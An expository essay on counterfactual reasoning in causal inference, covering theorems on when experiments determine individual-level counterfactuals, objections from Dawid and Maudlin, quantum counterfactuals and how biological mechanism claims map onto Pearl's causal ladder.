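Bareinboim and colleagues make such a change to their hospital example. It involves two kinds of resistant patient, both of which would die untreated. Because of how their doctors prescribe, one kind gets the drug only if their blood pressure is high, and the other only if it is normal. The change replaces 0.5% of the population from each kind. Unless someone intervenes on the drug itself, one replacement group always gets it and survives, and the other never gets it and dies. Every observation and experiment on blood pressure, treatment and survival gives the same results as before, but the share of patients who would survive whatever their blood pressure rises by half a percentage point.

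### Counterfactual questions that experiments can answer

The theorem guarantees that experiments leave at least one rung 3 quantity undetermined, but not that they leave all of them undetermined. Experiments alone can answer some counterfactual questions that involve looking back, so Pearl's claim in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that they can answer none is too strong. For example, we can ask what share of the cells that got the drug in the trial would have died without it. This question looks back at a condition those cells were never in, yet the answer is 20%, the death rate among the untreated cells, because the coin flip made the two groups alike.

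Even without randomisation in the original population, combining records with a trial can answer a question of this kind. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, mention that a simple piece of algebra suffices if the treatment has two values. Everyone either got the drug or did not, so

$$P(Y_1=1) = P(X=1, Y=1) + P(Y_1=1 \mid X=0)\,P(X=0)$$

In the hospital example, a trial would give the left side as 0.25. In the records, 21.5% of patients got the drug and survived, and 71% did not get it. So the share of untreated patients who would have survived on the drug, $P(Y_1=1 \mid X=0)$, is (0.25 − 0.215)/0.71, or 4.9%.

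The algebra does not determine whether those patients died, so it cannot give the 2.2% figure for untreated patients who died and would have lived on the drug. Calculating that figure required knowing the functions.

Bareinboim and colleagues use the same kind of quantity to show how counterfactuals can improve decisions. In their invented example, patients choose between a human doctor and an AI system. Of those who choose the AI, 90% survive, against 80% of those who choose the human. A randomised trial reverses the ranking, with about 94% surviving under the human and 89% under the AI. Splitting the patients by what they would choose for themselves gives a third picture:

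| | Survive with the human doctor | Survive with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who would choose the human | 80% | 85% |
| Patients who would choose the AI | 98% | 90% |

Each group would do better with the option it would not choose. A quarter of the patients would choose the human, so giving everyone the opposite of their choice would save 95% of them, slightly more than sending everyone to the human. The experimenter could measure all four figures by asking patients for their choice and then assigning the treatment by coin flip, whatever they say.

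In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim study collections of counterfactual quantities that become accessible to experiments under what they call counterfactual randomisation. They build causal diagrams for these collections and note that diagrams encoding stronger constraints are harder, and sometimes impossible, to refute with data.

Shpitser and Pearl ask which counterfactuals a scientist can compute from the causal diagram and the results of every experiment. They give a procedure that either produces a formula in terms of experimental results or establishes that no such formula exists. Some quite elaborate questions are answerable, such as how likely a patient is to have a symptom on one dose of a drug, given that the patient actually took a different dose and given how another symptom responds to a second drug. This question involves three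 different conditions, and its answer combines the results of two experiments. But the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment and not without it cannot in general be computed unless one adds an assumption.

The theorem also leaves out any knowledge added to the data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, and note that much of the work in their field consists of finding assumptions that allow inference from a lower rung. For example, if a biologist knew that the drug never saves a cell, only the nested population would fit. That knowledge is itself from rung 3, because it concerns a cell's outcomes both with and without the drug.

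### Are real mechanisms typical?

In special cases the hierarchy does collapse, and experiments determine the counterfactuals. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a fair coin sets $X$ and $Y$ copies $X$. Setting $X$ to 1 always gives $Y=1$, and setting it to 0 always gives $Y=0$. Any model that matches these results must have $Y$ copy $X$ in every individual, so the results settle what $Y$ would have been under the other value of $X$. Similarly, if every cell died with the drug and none died without it, the drug would have killed each treated cell.

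Experiments can determine counterfactuals even if the cause fixes the effect under only one condition. If no cell ever dies without the drug but 60% die with it, every death under the drug is due to the drug. Ibeling and Icard describe a longer chain of this sort, in which each variable is certain to be on if any earlier one is on and is set by a coin flip if all the earlier ones are off. Each variable is uncertain under only one setting of the earlier ones, and experiments determine all of the chain's counterfactuals.

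In the theorem, such cases are exceptional because they take up no volume in a space of models. But cells are not random draws from that space. In a model drawn from a smooth distribution, every variable would affect every later one in at least some individuals, whereas biologists usually expect most pairs of genes to have no direct effect on each other. Real mechanisms therefore almost certainly belong to a set of models that also has no volume, so a result about almost every model does not by itself establish the conclusion for a particular cell.

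But a mechanism can be special without causing collapse. Suppose a drug has no effect on any cell, and 30% of cells die in both arms. This population also lies on an edge of the tetrahedron, but the trial leaves the counterfactual open, because a drug that kills 30% of cells and saves another 30% would give the same result. A trial determines the counterfactual only when the outcome is certain in at least one arm, and it can show that this condition fails. In the dish, some cells die and some survive in each arm, so the counterfactual is open whatever one thinks about typical models.

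The theorem concerns only whether the data fix a quantity exactly, not how wide the range of possible values is. If 1% of cells die without the drug and 60% die with it, the theorem still applies, but the probability of necessity must lie between 98.3% and 100%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Measuring more about each cell can also bring a system closer to an exception. Suppose cells with low levels of some protein before treatment always died, cells with middling levels died only with the drug, and cells with high levels always survived. A trial that recorded the protein would give death rates of 0% or 100% at each level, with and without the drug, and the experimenter could work out that the population was nested. In practice, measurements seldom predict a cell's fate this well.

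*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) presents language models as real systems in which the hierarchy collapses. It treats them as causal models in which the same input can lead to different outputs. If one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the model causes, the probabilities on all three rungs take the same form. The paper attributes this to the unusual structure of language models and adds that the three kinds of probability still mean different things.

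The result also depends on how one models chance. If the background factors were redrawn for each condition instead of keeping their values, a cell's actual outcome would carry no information about its outcome under the other condition. This is the assumption behind the independent population.

### Why experiments cannot confirm an exception

Some statisticians object to arguments from measure zero because the answer depends on the choice of measure. Ibeling and Icard therefore proved a second version of the theorem that uses topology, the mathematics of nearness, instead of volume. This version also bears more directly on what a scientist could find out.

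Two sets of experimental results count as near each other if their probabilities are close. A set of possible results is open if, starting from any point in it, a small enough change in the probabilities stays within the set. "The drug kills at least some cells" describes an open set, because if the death rate is above zero, slightly different rates are too. "The drug kills every cell" does not, because any rate just below 100% falls outside the set.

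Openness matters because it determines which hypotheses statistical tests can verify. A hypothesis is verifiable if there is a series of tests, on larger and larger samples, whose chance of accepting it never exceeds some fixed limit when it is false and approaches 100% when it is true. Earlier work had shown that, for observational data, the verifiable hypotheses are exactly the open sets. Ibeling and Icard extend this result to a scientist who can draw samples from every conceivable experiment.

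An experimenter can verify that the drug kills some cells in the dish by seeing one die, if nothing else could have killed it, but cannot verify from any number of deaths that it kills every cell. Even if the true death rate were 99.99%, all the cells in a treated sample of 1,000 would die about nine times out of ten.

Ibeling and Icard prove that the set of experimental results for which rung 3 collapses to rung 2 is "meager". A meager set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and this one contains no nonempty open set. So even with unlimited data from every experiment, nobody could verify that a collapse occurs. Experiments can verify that there is no collapse, and in the dish, seeing deaths and survivors in both arms is enough to do so.

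The result still holds if the scientist knows the order in which the variables take their values. It also applies to particular quantities, such as the probability of necessity, and not just to rung 3 as a whole. If an assumption is strong enough to yield such quantities in general from experiments, experiments cannot verify it. For example, a trial cannot verify that the drug never saves a cell, because the nested population satisfies this assumption and the opposed one does not, yet both give the same trial results.

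An assumption that no experiment can verify may still be reasonable. Ibeling and Icard accept that scientists sometimes justify causal assumptions by what they already know about a system. They are more doubtful about the common argument that an assumption is justified because it excludes only a negligible set of models. "Negligible" has several mathematical senses, and they can conflict. For example, the number line can be split into two parts, one negligible because it has measure zero and the other because it is meager.

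### Feedback and continuous measurements

Both versions of the theorem make assumptions that cells may not satisfy. Bareinboim and colleagues assume a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, and no feedback loops. Ibeling and Icard allow infinitely many variables, provided that each has finitely many direct causes and that no chain of causes goes back forever. But their variables take discrete values, like "on" and "off", and their models also exclude loops. In 2021 they had begun work on a version for continuous variables. They expected similar theorems to hold for models with feedback but had not proved them.

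Using a separate variable for each moment often removes a loop. If genes A and B regulate each other, A's level at noon affects B's level at one o'clock, which affects A's level at two. No variable then affects itself, and because Ibeling and Icard allow infinitely many variables, the process can run indefinitely. This is an approximation, since it replaces continuous time with steps. Bareinboim and colleagues mention that, under fairly mild conditions, a structural causal model can serve as a simplified description of a system of differential equations.

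For the question about the dead cell, the argument from the three populations uses only the final outcomes with and without the drug. It therefore holds however many feedback loops the cell contains, as long as the cell ends up either dead or alive under each condition.

Biologists also tend to describe cells with coarse variables, such as the activity of a whole pathway instead of the levels of its many molecules. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for this case. For almost every detailed system, a coarse model may still give wrong counterfactuals even if it matches the system on every experiment once the detailed variables are translated into coarse ones.

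Experiments can leave counterfactuals undetermined when the outcome is continuous. Suppose the level of a protein is normally distributed across cells, with a standard deviation of 1, and a drug raises the average from 0 to 1 without changing the spread. The drug might raise the level by exactly 1 in every cell, in which case it lowers the level in none. It might instead turn a level of $y$ into $1 - y$, so that cells with the most protein end up with the least, and the level falls in 31% of cells. If the levels with and without the drug were independent within each cell, the drug would lower the level in 24% of cells. The distribution with the drug is the same in all three cases.

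Experiments also leave more undetermined when the outcome is continuous. In the dish, one extra number, such as the correlation between a cell's two outcomes, would complete the table. Wu and Wang point out that a correlation is not enough for a continuous outcome, because many joint distributions can share the same two separate distributions and the same correlation.

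## Whether a single cell has a definite counterfactual outcome

The populations of cells that fit the trial results differ in how each cell's outcome with the drug pairs with its outcome without it, but in all of them every cell has both outcomes. Some statisticians doubt that real cells do. If they are right, there may be no answer to whether a dead cell would have lived without the drug, which is a worse problem than having an answer that experiments cannot reach.

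### Dawid's objection

The statistician Philip Dawid argued against such questions in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000). Nobody can check an assumption about how an individual's two outcomes relate, because nobody ever sees both. Dawid also invokes a principle he calls Jeffreys's law, that two models should lead to the same conclusions if no observation could distinguish them. The nested and opposed populations violate this principle, because they have the same trial results but differ in how many of the dead cells the drug killed. Dawid recommends using models that cannot represent this difference.

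A model loses little as a guide to decisions if it doesn't specify what each cell would do both with and without the drug. Someone deciding whether to add the drug needs the death rate with it and the death rate without it, and the model can still contain both rates. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that a structural causal model is no better for estimating the effects of interventions than a model that contains only probabilities.

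According to Dawid's *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), his 2000 paper made an exception for finding the cause of something that has already happened, where some counterfactual logic "appears unavoidable". The title of the 2000 paper, however, suggests that he would drop counterfactuals everywhere.

Courts face this problem. Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug made by Pfizer, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that the drug can cause diabetes and that it caused theirs. Pfizer won. The court found the first point unproven for doses up to 40 mg, left it open for 80 mg, and found the second unproven in the two test cases. One of the women, whom Dawid and Musio call Juanita, is known to have taken the drug and developed diabetes, but it is uncertain whether the drug caused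 her diabetes.

### Pearl's reply

Pearl answered Dawid in a *Comment* (2000) in the same journal issue, arguing that ordinary scientific laws already contain counterfactuals. Suppose a resistor carries 2 amperes at 10 volts. By Ohm's law, the voltage would have been 15 volts if the current had been 3 amperes. Nobody calls this claim metaphysical, even though the resistor can't carry both currents at once.

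He also argues that if a conclusion about counterfactuals has no practical consequences, getting it wrong does no harm, and if it does have consequences, they will show whether it was right. The Lipitor case is hard to reconcile with this argument, because the verdict decides who pays, but nothing that happens afterwards will reveal whether Juanita would have stayed healthy without the drug.

Dawid had used the example of a person who takes an aspirin, loses their headache, and asks whether the aspirin was the reason. Pearl reads this question as a prediction about the next headache. An experimenter could follow people through several headaches and check whether those who recovered after taking aspirin once are more likely than average to benefit from it again. The test assumes that people's characteristics stay the same.

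The test cannot be done on a dead cell, and it is also hard to reconcile with another part of Pearl's reply. Dawid had called it fatalistic to suppose that each patient has a settled response to each treatment. Pearl answers that the background factors $u$ include everything that might affect the reaction, before and after the treatment, and are not a fixed trait of the person. But then the next headache comes with a different $u$, so its outcome is evidence about the person's general tendencies and does not settle what would have happened the first time. Dawid and Musio likewise point out that if $u$ were a lasting trait, the same treatment would produce the same result every time, which is seldom reasonable to assume.

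Pearl has a stronger case when he says that a language without counterfactuals cannot express some important questions. He compares Dawid's proposal to banning division to avoid dividing by zero. In 1988, the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins gave a reason why biologists and courts need such questions. They distinguish excess cases, the extra cases in an exposed group, from etiologic cases, which the exposure caused. In the dish, there are 40 excess deaths per 100 treated cells. The drug may have caused more than 40, because it may also have saved some cells.

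The argument continued when Pearl (2022) wrote in *Causation and decision* that Dawid's later framework was compatible in many respects with causal diagrams. Dawid (2022) replied in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* that Pearl had misunderstood it.

### Maudlin's lamp

The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a different objection in a 2019 review of *The Book of Why* for Boston Review. He thinks the ladder has too many rungs. Someone holding a fragile lamp over a stone floor might want to let go to swat a fly, but hold on because they foresee that the lamp would shatter. They are then committed to the claim that the lamp would have shattered if they had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can reason on rung 2 without also reasoning on rung 3.

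Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why* (2019) that an intervention can be phrased as a counterfactual, but that this isn't necessary for population averages. Erasing arrows in a causal diagram is enough, and randomised trials can check the result. However, some counterfactual questions, such as whether a drug caused a particular man's death, can't be expressed using $do(x)$.

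The lamp example also makes the rungs look closer than they usually are, because a dropped Tiffany lamp is certain to break. If only 60% of dropped lamps broke, someone who held on to a lamp for reasons unrelated to its sturdiness could conclude that it would have had a 60% chance of breaking, which is a rung 2 figure applied to one lamp. We also know that a lamp broken by a fall would have stayed intact if held, because lamps do not shatter in people's hands. Cells die both with and without the drug, so a treated cell that died might have died without it.

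Bareinboim and colleagues answer Maudlin's and Dawid's doubts by arguing that if a structural causal model can represent a system, all three rungs exist for that system, whether or not anyone knows the model. This follows from the definition of such a model, since its functions and $u$ together determine every outcome. But it relies on an assumption Dawid doubts, that something fixes each individual's outcome under a condition it was never in.

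### Chance events after the drug arrives

Suppose a cell's fate depends partly on chance events after a drug arrives, such as whether the cell makes a burst of some protective protein in the next few hours. The cell makes no burst and dies. To work out what would have happened without the drug, a modeller must decide whether the cell would still have made no burst.

Suppose half the cells in the dish are "primed" when the drug arrives. Primed cells die 40% of the time without the drug and 80% of the time with it. Unprimed cells never die without the drug and die 40% of the time with it. The overall death rates are still 20% without the drug and 60% with it. Cells of the same kind are identical when the drug arrives, and which of them die is random.

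One option is fresh chance: the events in the untreated world are a new draw, independent of what actually happened. Dawid suggested this kind of model in 2000. Some variables, here whether the cell was primed, have the same value in both worlds, and the rest vary independently. Primed cells are twice as likely as unprimed ones to die with the drug, so they make up two thirds of the treated dead. Without the drug, a primed cell would have had a 60% chance of living, and an unprimed cell would certainly have lived. Writing $s$ for the kind of cell, the probability of necessity is

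$$\sum_s P(Y=0 \mid X=0, s)\,P(s \mid X=1, Y=1) = 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.73$$

The other option is to keep the chance factors the same in both worlds, as Pearl's method does by holding $U$ fixed. Suppose a single number $v$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, represents those factors, and a cell dies whenever $v$ is below its risk of death. If the drug raises that risk, every cell that dies without the drug also dies with it.

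Even this does not settle the matter, because a low $v$ might favor death with the drug but survival without it. For example, $v$ might reflect how soon the cell next divides, and the drug might kill cells that divide early, while untreated cells die if they wait too long. The third column below shows this case, in which an untreated cell dies if $v$ is above 1 minus its risk.

| | Fresh chance | Same chance, same direction | Same chance, opposite direction |
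|---|---|---|---|
| Die either way | 16% | 20% | 10% |
| Die only with the drug | 44% | 40% | 50% |
| Die only without the drug | 4% | 0% | 10% |
| Survive either way | 36% | 40% | 30% |
| Total deaths with the drug | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Total deaths without the drug | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability of necessity | 73% | 67% | 83% |

The fresh-chance figure also depends on what the modeller keeps the same between the worlds. Redrawing everything, including whether the cell was primed, would raise the probability of necessity to 80%.

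Pearl would say that events in a cell look random only because we do not know the underlying conditions. He calls his models Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace, who held this view of randomness and thought nature's laws were deterministic. Pearl adds that only quantum phenomena might conflict with such models. If he is right about cells, some $u$ determines whether the burst occurs. But the answer would still depend on exactly how the drug was withheld. Adding plain solvent stirs the liquid differently from adding nothing, and a small difference in how molecules move might determine whether there is a burst. Dawid and Musio find the same ambiguity in Juanita's case, where the alternative to three years on 80 mg might be two years, or 40 mg, or no drug at all.

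Experiments are needed to determine how much of a cell's fate is already fixed when the drug arrives, and comparing sister cells provides some evidence.

### Risks instead of outcomes

A stochastic counterfactual model gives each individual a probability of the outcome under each condition, rather than a definite outcome. For example, a primed cell might have a 40% risk of death without the drug and an 80% risk with it. Definite outcomes are the special case in which every risk is 0% or 100%. Robins and Greenland used this idea in 1989, and VanderWeele and Robins (2012) define it in general terms in *Stochastic Counterfactuals and Stochastic Sufficient Causes*.

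The drug's effect on a primed cell is then a 40-percentage-point increase in its chance of dying, and the modeller need not decide whether the same chance events would have occurred in both worlds. If they would have been drawn afresh without the drug, a primed cell that died with it would have had a 60% chance of living. If the chance is irreducible, there is nothing more to know about whether that cell would have lived.

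This removes the assumption of determinism, but the gap between rungs 2 and 3 remains. The trial's two death rates are consistent with a dish in which every cell has risks of 20% and 60%, and also with one in which every risk is 0% or 100%. An experimenter who can recognise primed cells can estimate their average risks from separate groups, but those cells may still differ in ways nobody has measured.

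### Lewis's nearest worlds

Philosophers have long argued about what to hold fixed when imagining that things had gone differently. David Lewis gave an influential answer in the 1970s. For Lewis, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is more like the actual world, overall, than any world with A but without C. He ranked what counts towards likeness:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
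2. Make the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

The nearest world in which the dead cell did not receive the drug would match ours until just before the experimenter added it. Some small departure would then keep the drug out, and events would follow the laws of nature from there. If those laws are deterministic, the cell either lives or dies in that world, so the counterfactual is either true or false.

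Dawid and Musio object that this only shifts the problem, because someone still has to judge which world is closest. In their example, American states sued tobacco companies for hiding the dangers of smoking and claimed the extra cost to their health services. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, many smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The claim for damages seems to need a world in which people were healthier but lived exactly as long as they did, even though the companies' silence affected how long they lived. Dawid and Musio do not see how a structural causal model could accommodate this. They call the choice of what to hold fixed "a matter of imagination rather than science".

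Pearl's approach doesn't need judgements of overall similarity, because anyone can apply his three steps to a given model. But the modeller still has to choose what goes into $U$. In the dish, that choice determines whether the answer is 67% or 73%.

### Quantum measurements

In the orthodox reading of quantum theory, some events have no hidden cause that determines them. Banerjee, Laverick and Wiseman (2025), in *Counterfactual quantum measurements*, adapt Lewis's account of counterfactuals to such events. They hold fixed everything the imagined change does not influence, including facts nobody knows, and resample the rest.

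In their simplest example, two physicists in distant laboratories, Alice and Bob, each measure one particle of an entangled pair. If they measure along the same axis, they always get opposite results. Alice measures along the vertical axis and gets "up". Bob measures along a diagonal axis, halfway between vertical and horizontal, and Alice does not know his result. She asks how likely she would have been to get "right" if she had measured along the horizontal axis.

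Alice's choice could not have influenced Bob's result, because no signal could have reached him in time, so his result stays fixed. Given that she got "up", there is a probability of about 85% that Bob got the diagonal result nearer to "down". If he did, she would have got "right" with probability about 85%, and otherwise with probability about 15%. Averaging over Bob's two possible results gives exactly 3/4. Ignoring Alice's actual result would give 1/2. An earlier extension of Pearl's three steps to quantum theory also gives 1/2, because it carries over only classical noise from the actual world, and this experiment has none.

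Banerjee and colleagues call the answer a "supposability", to avoid suggesting that anyone could simply observe it as a frequency. They do not assume a joint distribution over the outcomes of the measurement Alice made and the one she did not make. The calculation has the same form as the fresh-chance sum for the dish, with Bob's result in place of the kind of cell. So a counterfactual question can have a precise probability as its answer even if no definite outcome exists. That probability depends on the rule for what to hold fixed, and no measurement tests that rule.

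Their sequel, *Counterfactual quantum measurements: a general treatment using hybrid causal models* (2026), uses a causal diagram to determine what to hold fixed. If Alice can send Bob a signal that changes his later measurements, the results of those measurements are not held fixed. Similarly, if dying cells in a dish release signals, the later behaviour of a cell's neighbours would depend on whether that cell died, so it would not be held fixed either.

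The sequel also discusses a result by Wang and Zhang, who show that certain quantum experiments would rule out the combination of two assumptions: that potential outcomes exist for every combination of settings, and that they are independent of the experimenter's free choices. Banerjee and colleagues point out that even Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic version of quantum theory, does not satisfy the first assumption. The result concerns entangled particles, so it is not by itself a reason to think that a tumour cell lacks definite outcomes.

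### Treating the pairing as a choice

If trials cannot determine how outcomes pair up, a modeller can choose a pairing and state it. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, designs models for this purpose. One part of the model contains the distribution of outcomes under each intervention, which experiments can usually test. The other part is a coupling, a way of pairing outcomes across those distributions, which the modeller chooses.

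De Lara's example is an invented trial of a medicine at doses from 0 to 10. Health scores at each dose are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. One patient got dose 4 and scored 5, far below average. The trial does not determine what she would have scored at dose 6. De Lara gives three models that fit it equally well:

- If patients keep their rank, she would have scored 6.9.
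- If the ranks reverse, so that the patients who do worst at dose 4 do best at dose 6, she would have scored 12.6.
- If the two scores are positively but imperfectly correlated, at about 0.6, her score would have been around 8.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

With ordinary structural equations, a modeller can make this choice without noticing. Writing the score as an average for the dose plus a noise term already assumes that patients keep their rank. Changing the average curve alters the predicted trial results but not the ranks. To reverse the ranks, the modeller has to flip the sign of the noise between the two doses. In De Lara's format, the modeller can replace the coupling without changing the trial results.

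The format requires a known causal diagram in which the background factors of different variables are independent, so it does not apply when there is hidden confounding.

De Lara calls the choice of coupling arbitrary and unfalsifiable. Trials alone cannot falsify the choice, but calling it arbitrary goes too far when the cell's biology is partly known. If a drug works by strengthening a death signal that cells already produce, a biologist has some reason to expect that cells that would die without the drug would also die with it. The biologist could express that belief as a coupling. A colleague who suspected that the drug also protects some cells could choose a different coupling that predicts the same death rates.

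## Which claims about biological mechanisms are counterfactual

A biologist who chooses a coupling based on how the drug kills cells is using knowledge of a mechanism. Although mechanisms explain why things happened, not every claim about them is on rung 3. Many of biologists' claims about mechanisms are on rung 2, and ordinary experiments can establish them.

### What a mechanism is

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting and a finishing condition. At a synapse, for example, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the next neuron and change its voltage. The neurons, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are the activities. If a biologist draws A → B →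 C but cannot name the activity behind an arrow, the explanation has a gap there.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), many later philosophers dropped this definition's requirement of regularity, so that a process that happens only once can have a mechanism too. They also allow mechanisms that involve chance.

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, doubts that a list of activities is enough. His example is how the bacterium *E. coli* switches on the enzymes that digest lactose, a kind of sugar. Without lactose, a repressor protein binds to the DNA and blocks the enzyme genes. When lactose is present, a molecule made from it disables the repressor, and the bacterium makes the enzymes. Lactose causes the enzymes to appear only by removing this block, with no obvious transfer of energy from the lactose to the enzymes.

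Woodward therefore defines causes by what would happen under an intervention. A barometer reading goes along with storms, but setting the dial by hand would not change the weather, so the reading does not cause them. On his account, a model of a mechanism must:

- describe organised parts;
- give, for each part, a relationship that continues to hold when someone intervenes on its input;
- allow each of these relationships to change without disturbing the others;
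- show how the output would vary if someone changed the inputs or the parts.

The third condition is the autonomy that structural causal models assume of their functions.

Woodward calls his view "a counterfactual account" in his subtitle and speaks of "interventionist counterfactuals". In Pearl's terms these are rung 2 claims, because they concern what happens when someone sets a variable. Philosophers use "counterfactual" for almost any statement about what would happen if something were different, whereas Pearl reserves rung 3 for statements that compare one individual across conditions. Much of the confusion about mechanisms and rung 3 comes from this difference in usage.

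In *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics*, Tejada-Lapuerta, Bertin and colleagues (2025) distinguish biological causality, which looks for the chain of physical interactions and chemical reactions from cause to effect, from probabilistic causality, which looks for statistical relationships that stay the same unless someone intervenes on them directly. They think the two match well in single-cell data because biochemical interactions produce robust associations. The match is imperfect, though, since one arrow between two genes may stand for dozens of reactions, and a protein may bind to a gene's DNA without changing the gene's activity. Neither kind of causality requires comparing a cell with itself under another condition.

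### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Rung | What the claim compares |
|---|---|---|
| Cells with more of A tend to have more of B | 1 | Different undisturbed cells |
| Gene A regulates gene B | 2 | Cells with A altered and cells without |
| Gene A acts before gene B in a pathway | 2 | Normal cells, single mutants and double mutants |
| Genes A and B are redundant | 2 | The same four groups |
| The drug kills cells even if protein M is held fixed | 2 | Cells with and without the drug, all with M at one level |
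| Three quarters of the drug's effect passes through M | 3 | Each cell on the drug with the M it has, and with the M it would have had without the drug |
| This mutation caused this tumour | 3 | A patient and the same patient without the mutation |

If knocking down gene A in randomly chosen cells changes the level of gene B, A affects B in at least some cells. But A can also affect B without the experiment showing it, because the knockdown might raise B in some cells and lower it in others while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The claim that A affects B in no cell is therefore a rung 3 claim, which the experiment can't establish.

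Adding a context does not by itself move a claim up a rung. In the definition used by Bareinboim and colleagues, a claim about B under the knockdown among cells with a high level of a third gene, C, is on rung 2 if C is also measured under the knockdown. The same claim about cells that would have had a high level of C without the knockdown mixes two conditions, so it is on rung 3 unless someone can measure C beforehand and rely on it not to change.

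The lactose system shows how biologists use mutants to work out which step in a pathway comes first. $I$ is the gene for the repressor, and $Z$ is the gene for one of the enzymes.

| Strain | Makes the enzyme without lactose? | Makes the enzyme with lactose? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | Yes |
| $I$ broken | Yes | Yes |
| $Z$ broken | No | No |
| Both broken | No | No |

Lactose has no effect once the repressor is gone, so lactose must act through the repressor. The repressor has no effect once $Z$ is broken, so it must act before $Z$. If lactose switched on the enzyme genes directly, a strain lacking the repressor would make no enzyme without lactose.

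Woodward also describes bacteria with both genes broken that receive DNA carrying working copies. They make the enzyme for a while and then stop, presumably because enough repressor has built up to block the enzyme's gene.

These comparisons are all between separate cultures, so the order of the steps is a rung 2 conclusion. It still depends on assumptions about the mutations, for example that each one completely removes its gene's function. If the two single mutants look alike, a double mutant that looks like both gives no information about order.

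Suppose a cell survives as long as gene A or gene B works. Removing either gene alone has no effect, but removing both kills the cell. The claim that the genes are redundant is about $P(Y \mid do(A=0, B=0))$, which is on rung 2 because a single intervention can remove both genes.

Knocking out two genes one at a time does not determine the effect of knocking out both, because the single knockouts can look the same as they would if neither gene mattered. So there are gaps within rung 2 as well as between rungs. Closing this one takes many experiments, because 20,000 genes form about 200 million pairs.

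Double knockouts can also help when single ones do have an effect. *Virtual Cells* (Noutahi, Hartford and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for computer models of cells, mentions that two knockouts may look similar because the two proteins form a complex or because the genes have redundant roles. If the proteins work only as a complex, removing both should do no more harm than removing one. Whether two genes back each other up within an individual cell is a rung 3 question, though experiments can sometimes answer it.

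Suppose researchers engineer a mutation into randomly chosen mice. Tumours develop in 60% of the mice with the mutation and 15% of those without it. The claim that the mutation raises the risk of a tumour by 45 percentage points is on rung 2.

Whether the mutation caused the tumour in one particular mouse is a rung 3 question if "caused" means that the mouse would have stayed healthy without the mutation. The probability of necessity is the probability that this is true of a randomly chosen mouse with the mutation and a tumour, and here it lies between 75% and 100%. For a human patient, a further problem is that nobody assigned the mutation at random.

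Doctors can more easily find out whether a tumour depends on the mutation now. Vemurafenib, a drug that inhibits the protein RAF, works against melanomas with the V600E mutation. Researchers could grow cells from one patient's melanoma with and without the drug and see whether the treated cells stop growing. If they did, that would be evidence that the tumour still needs the mutant protein, but not that it would never have formed without the mutation.

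Redundancy also complicates claims about individual cases. If a tumour carries two mutations, either of which would have been enough to produce it, it would still have formed if one of them had been absent. By the counterfactual test, neither mutation caused the tumour, although removing both would have prevented it.

### A question that looks counterfactual

Lobentanzer, Rodriguez-Mier and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular causality in the advent of foundation models*, write that the inferences biomedical researchers want are often counterfactual. They give the example of whether inhibiting RAF would lower ERK activity if the medium contained epidermal growth factor. RAF and ERK belong to a chain of proteins that passes growth signals through the cell, and epidermal growth factor sets off the chain. Lobentanzer and colleagues contrast this question with a finding they class as interventional,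 that targeting RAF with the gene-editing tool CRISPR lowers ERK activity.

The only difference between the two examples is the growth factor, and an experimenter can add that to the medium. Four sets of dishes, with and without the inhibitor and with and without the growth factor, would answer the question. In Pearl's notation it asks for

$$P(\text{ERK} \mid do(\text{RAF inhibitor}),\ do(\text{growth factor}))$$

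and compares this with the same expression without the inhibitor. It has the same form as the question of whether bacteria without a repressor make the enzyme when lactose is present. The word "would" makes it sound counterfactual, but it is on rung 2.

The label would still not fit if researchers had tested the inhibitor only in a medium without growth factor. Predicting its effect with growth factor would then require assumptions about how the growth factor changes the cell's response. But both effects are rung 2 quantities, as with single and double knockouts, and researchers could measure the missing one by doing the experiment.

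A slightly different question is on rung 3. Suppose that after treatment with the inhibitor, ERK is active in 30% of cells without the growth factor and in 70% with it. Of the cells in which ERK is inactive with the inhibitor alone, what share would have had active ERK if the growth factor had been present? The growth factor must turn ERK on in at least 40% of all cells to account for the rise, and could do so in as many as 70%. Since 70% of all cells have inactive ERK with the inhibitor alone, the share is between 57% and 100%. Data from the four sets of dishes do not narrow this range further.

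It also matters whether the individual is a cell or a dish. Two dishes from the same culture, each with millions of cells, will usually have almost identical average ERK activity under the same conditions. The result from one dish is then a good estimate of the result the other would have given under those conditions.

### How much of an effect passes through one protein

Biologists who know that a drug kills cells often want to know how. Suppose the drug harms cells partly by raising the level of a protein M, which helps kill them, and partly in other ways. Researchers call the study of these routes mediation analysis, and they call M the mediator.

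In the dish of tumour cells, suppose M is either high or low. It is high in 25% of cells without the drug and in 75% of cells with it. An experimenter who can set both the drug and M finds these death rates:

| | M held low | M held high |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10% | 50% |
| Drug | 15% | 75% |

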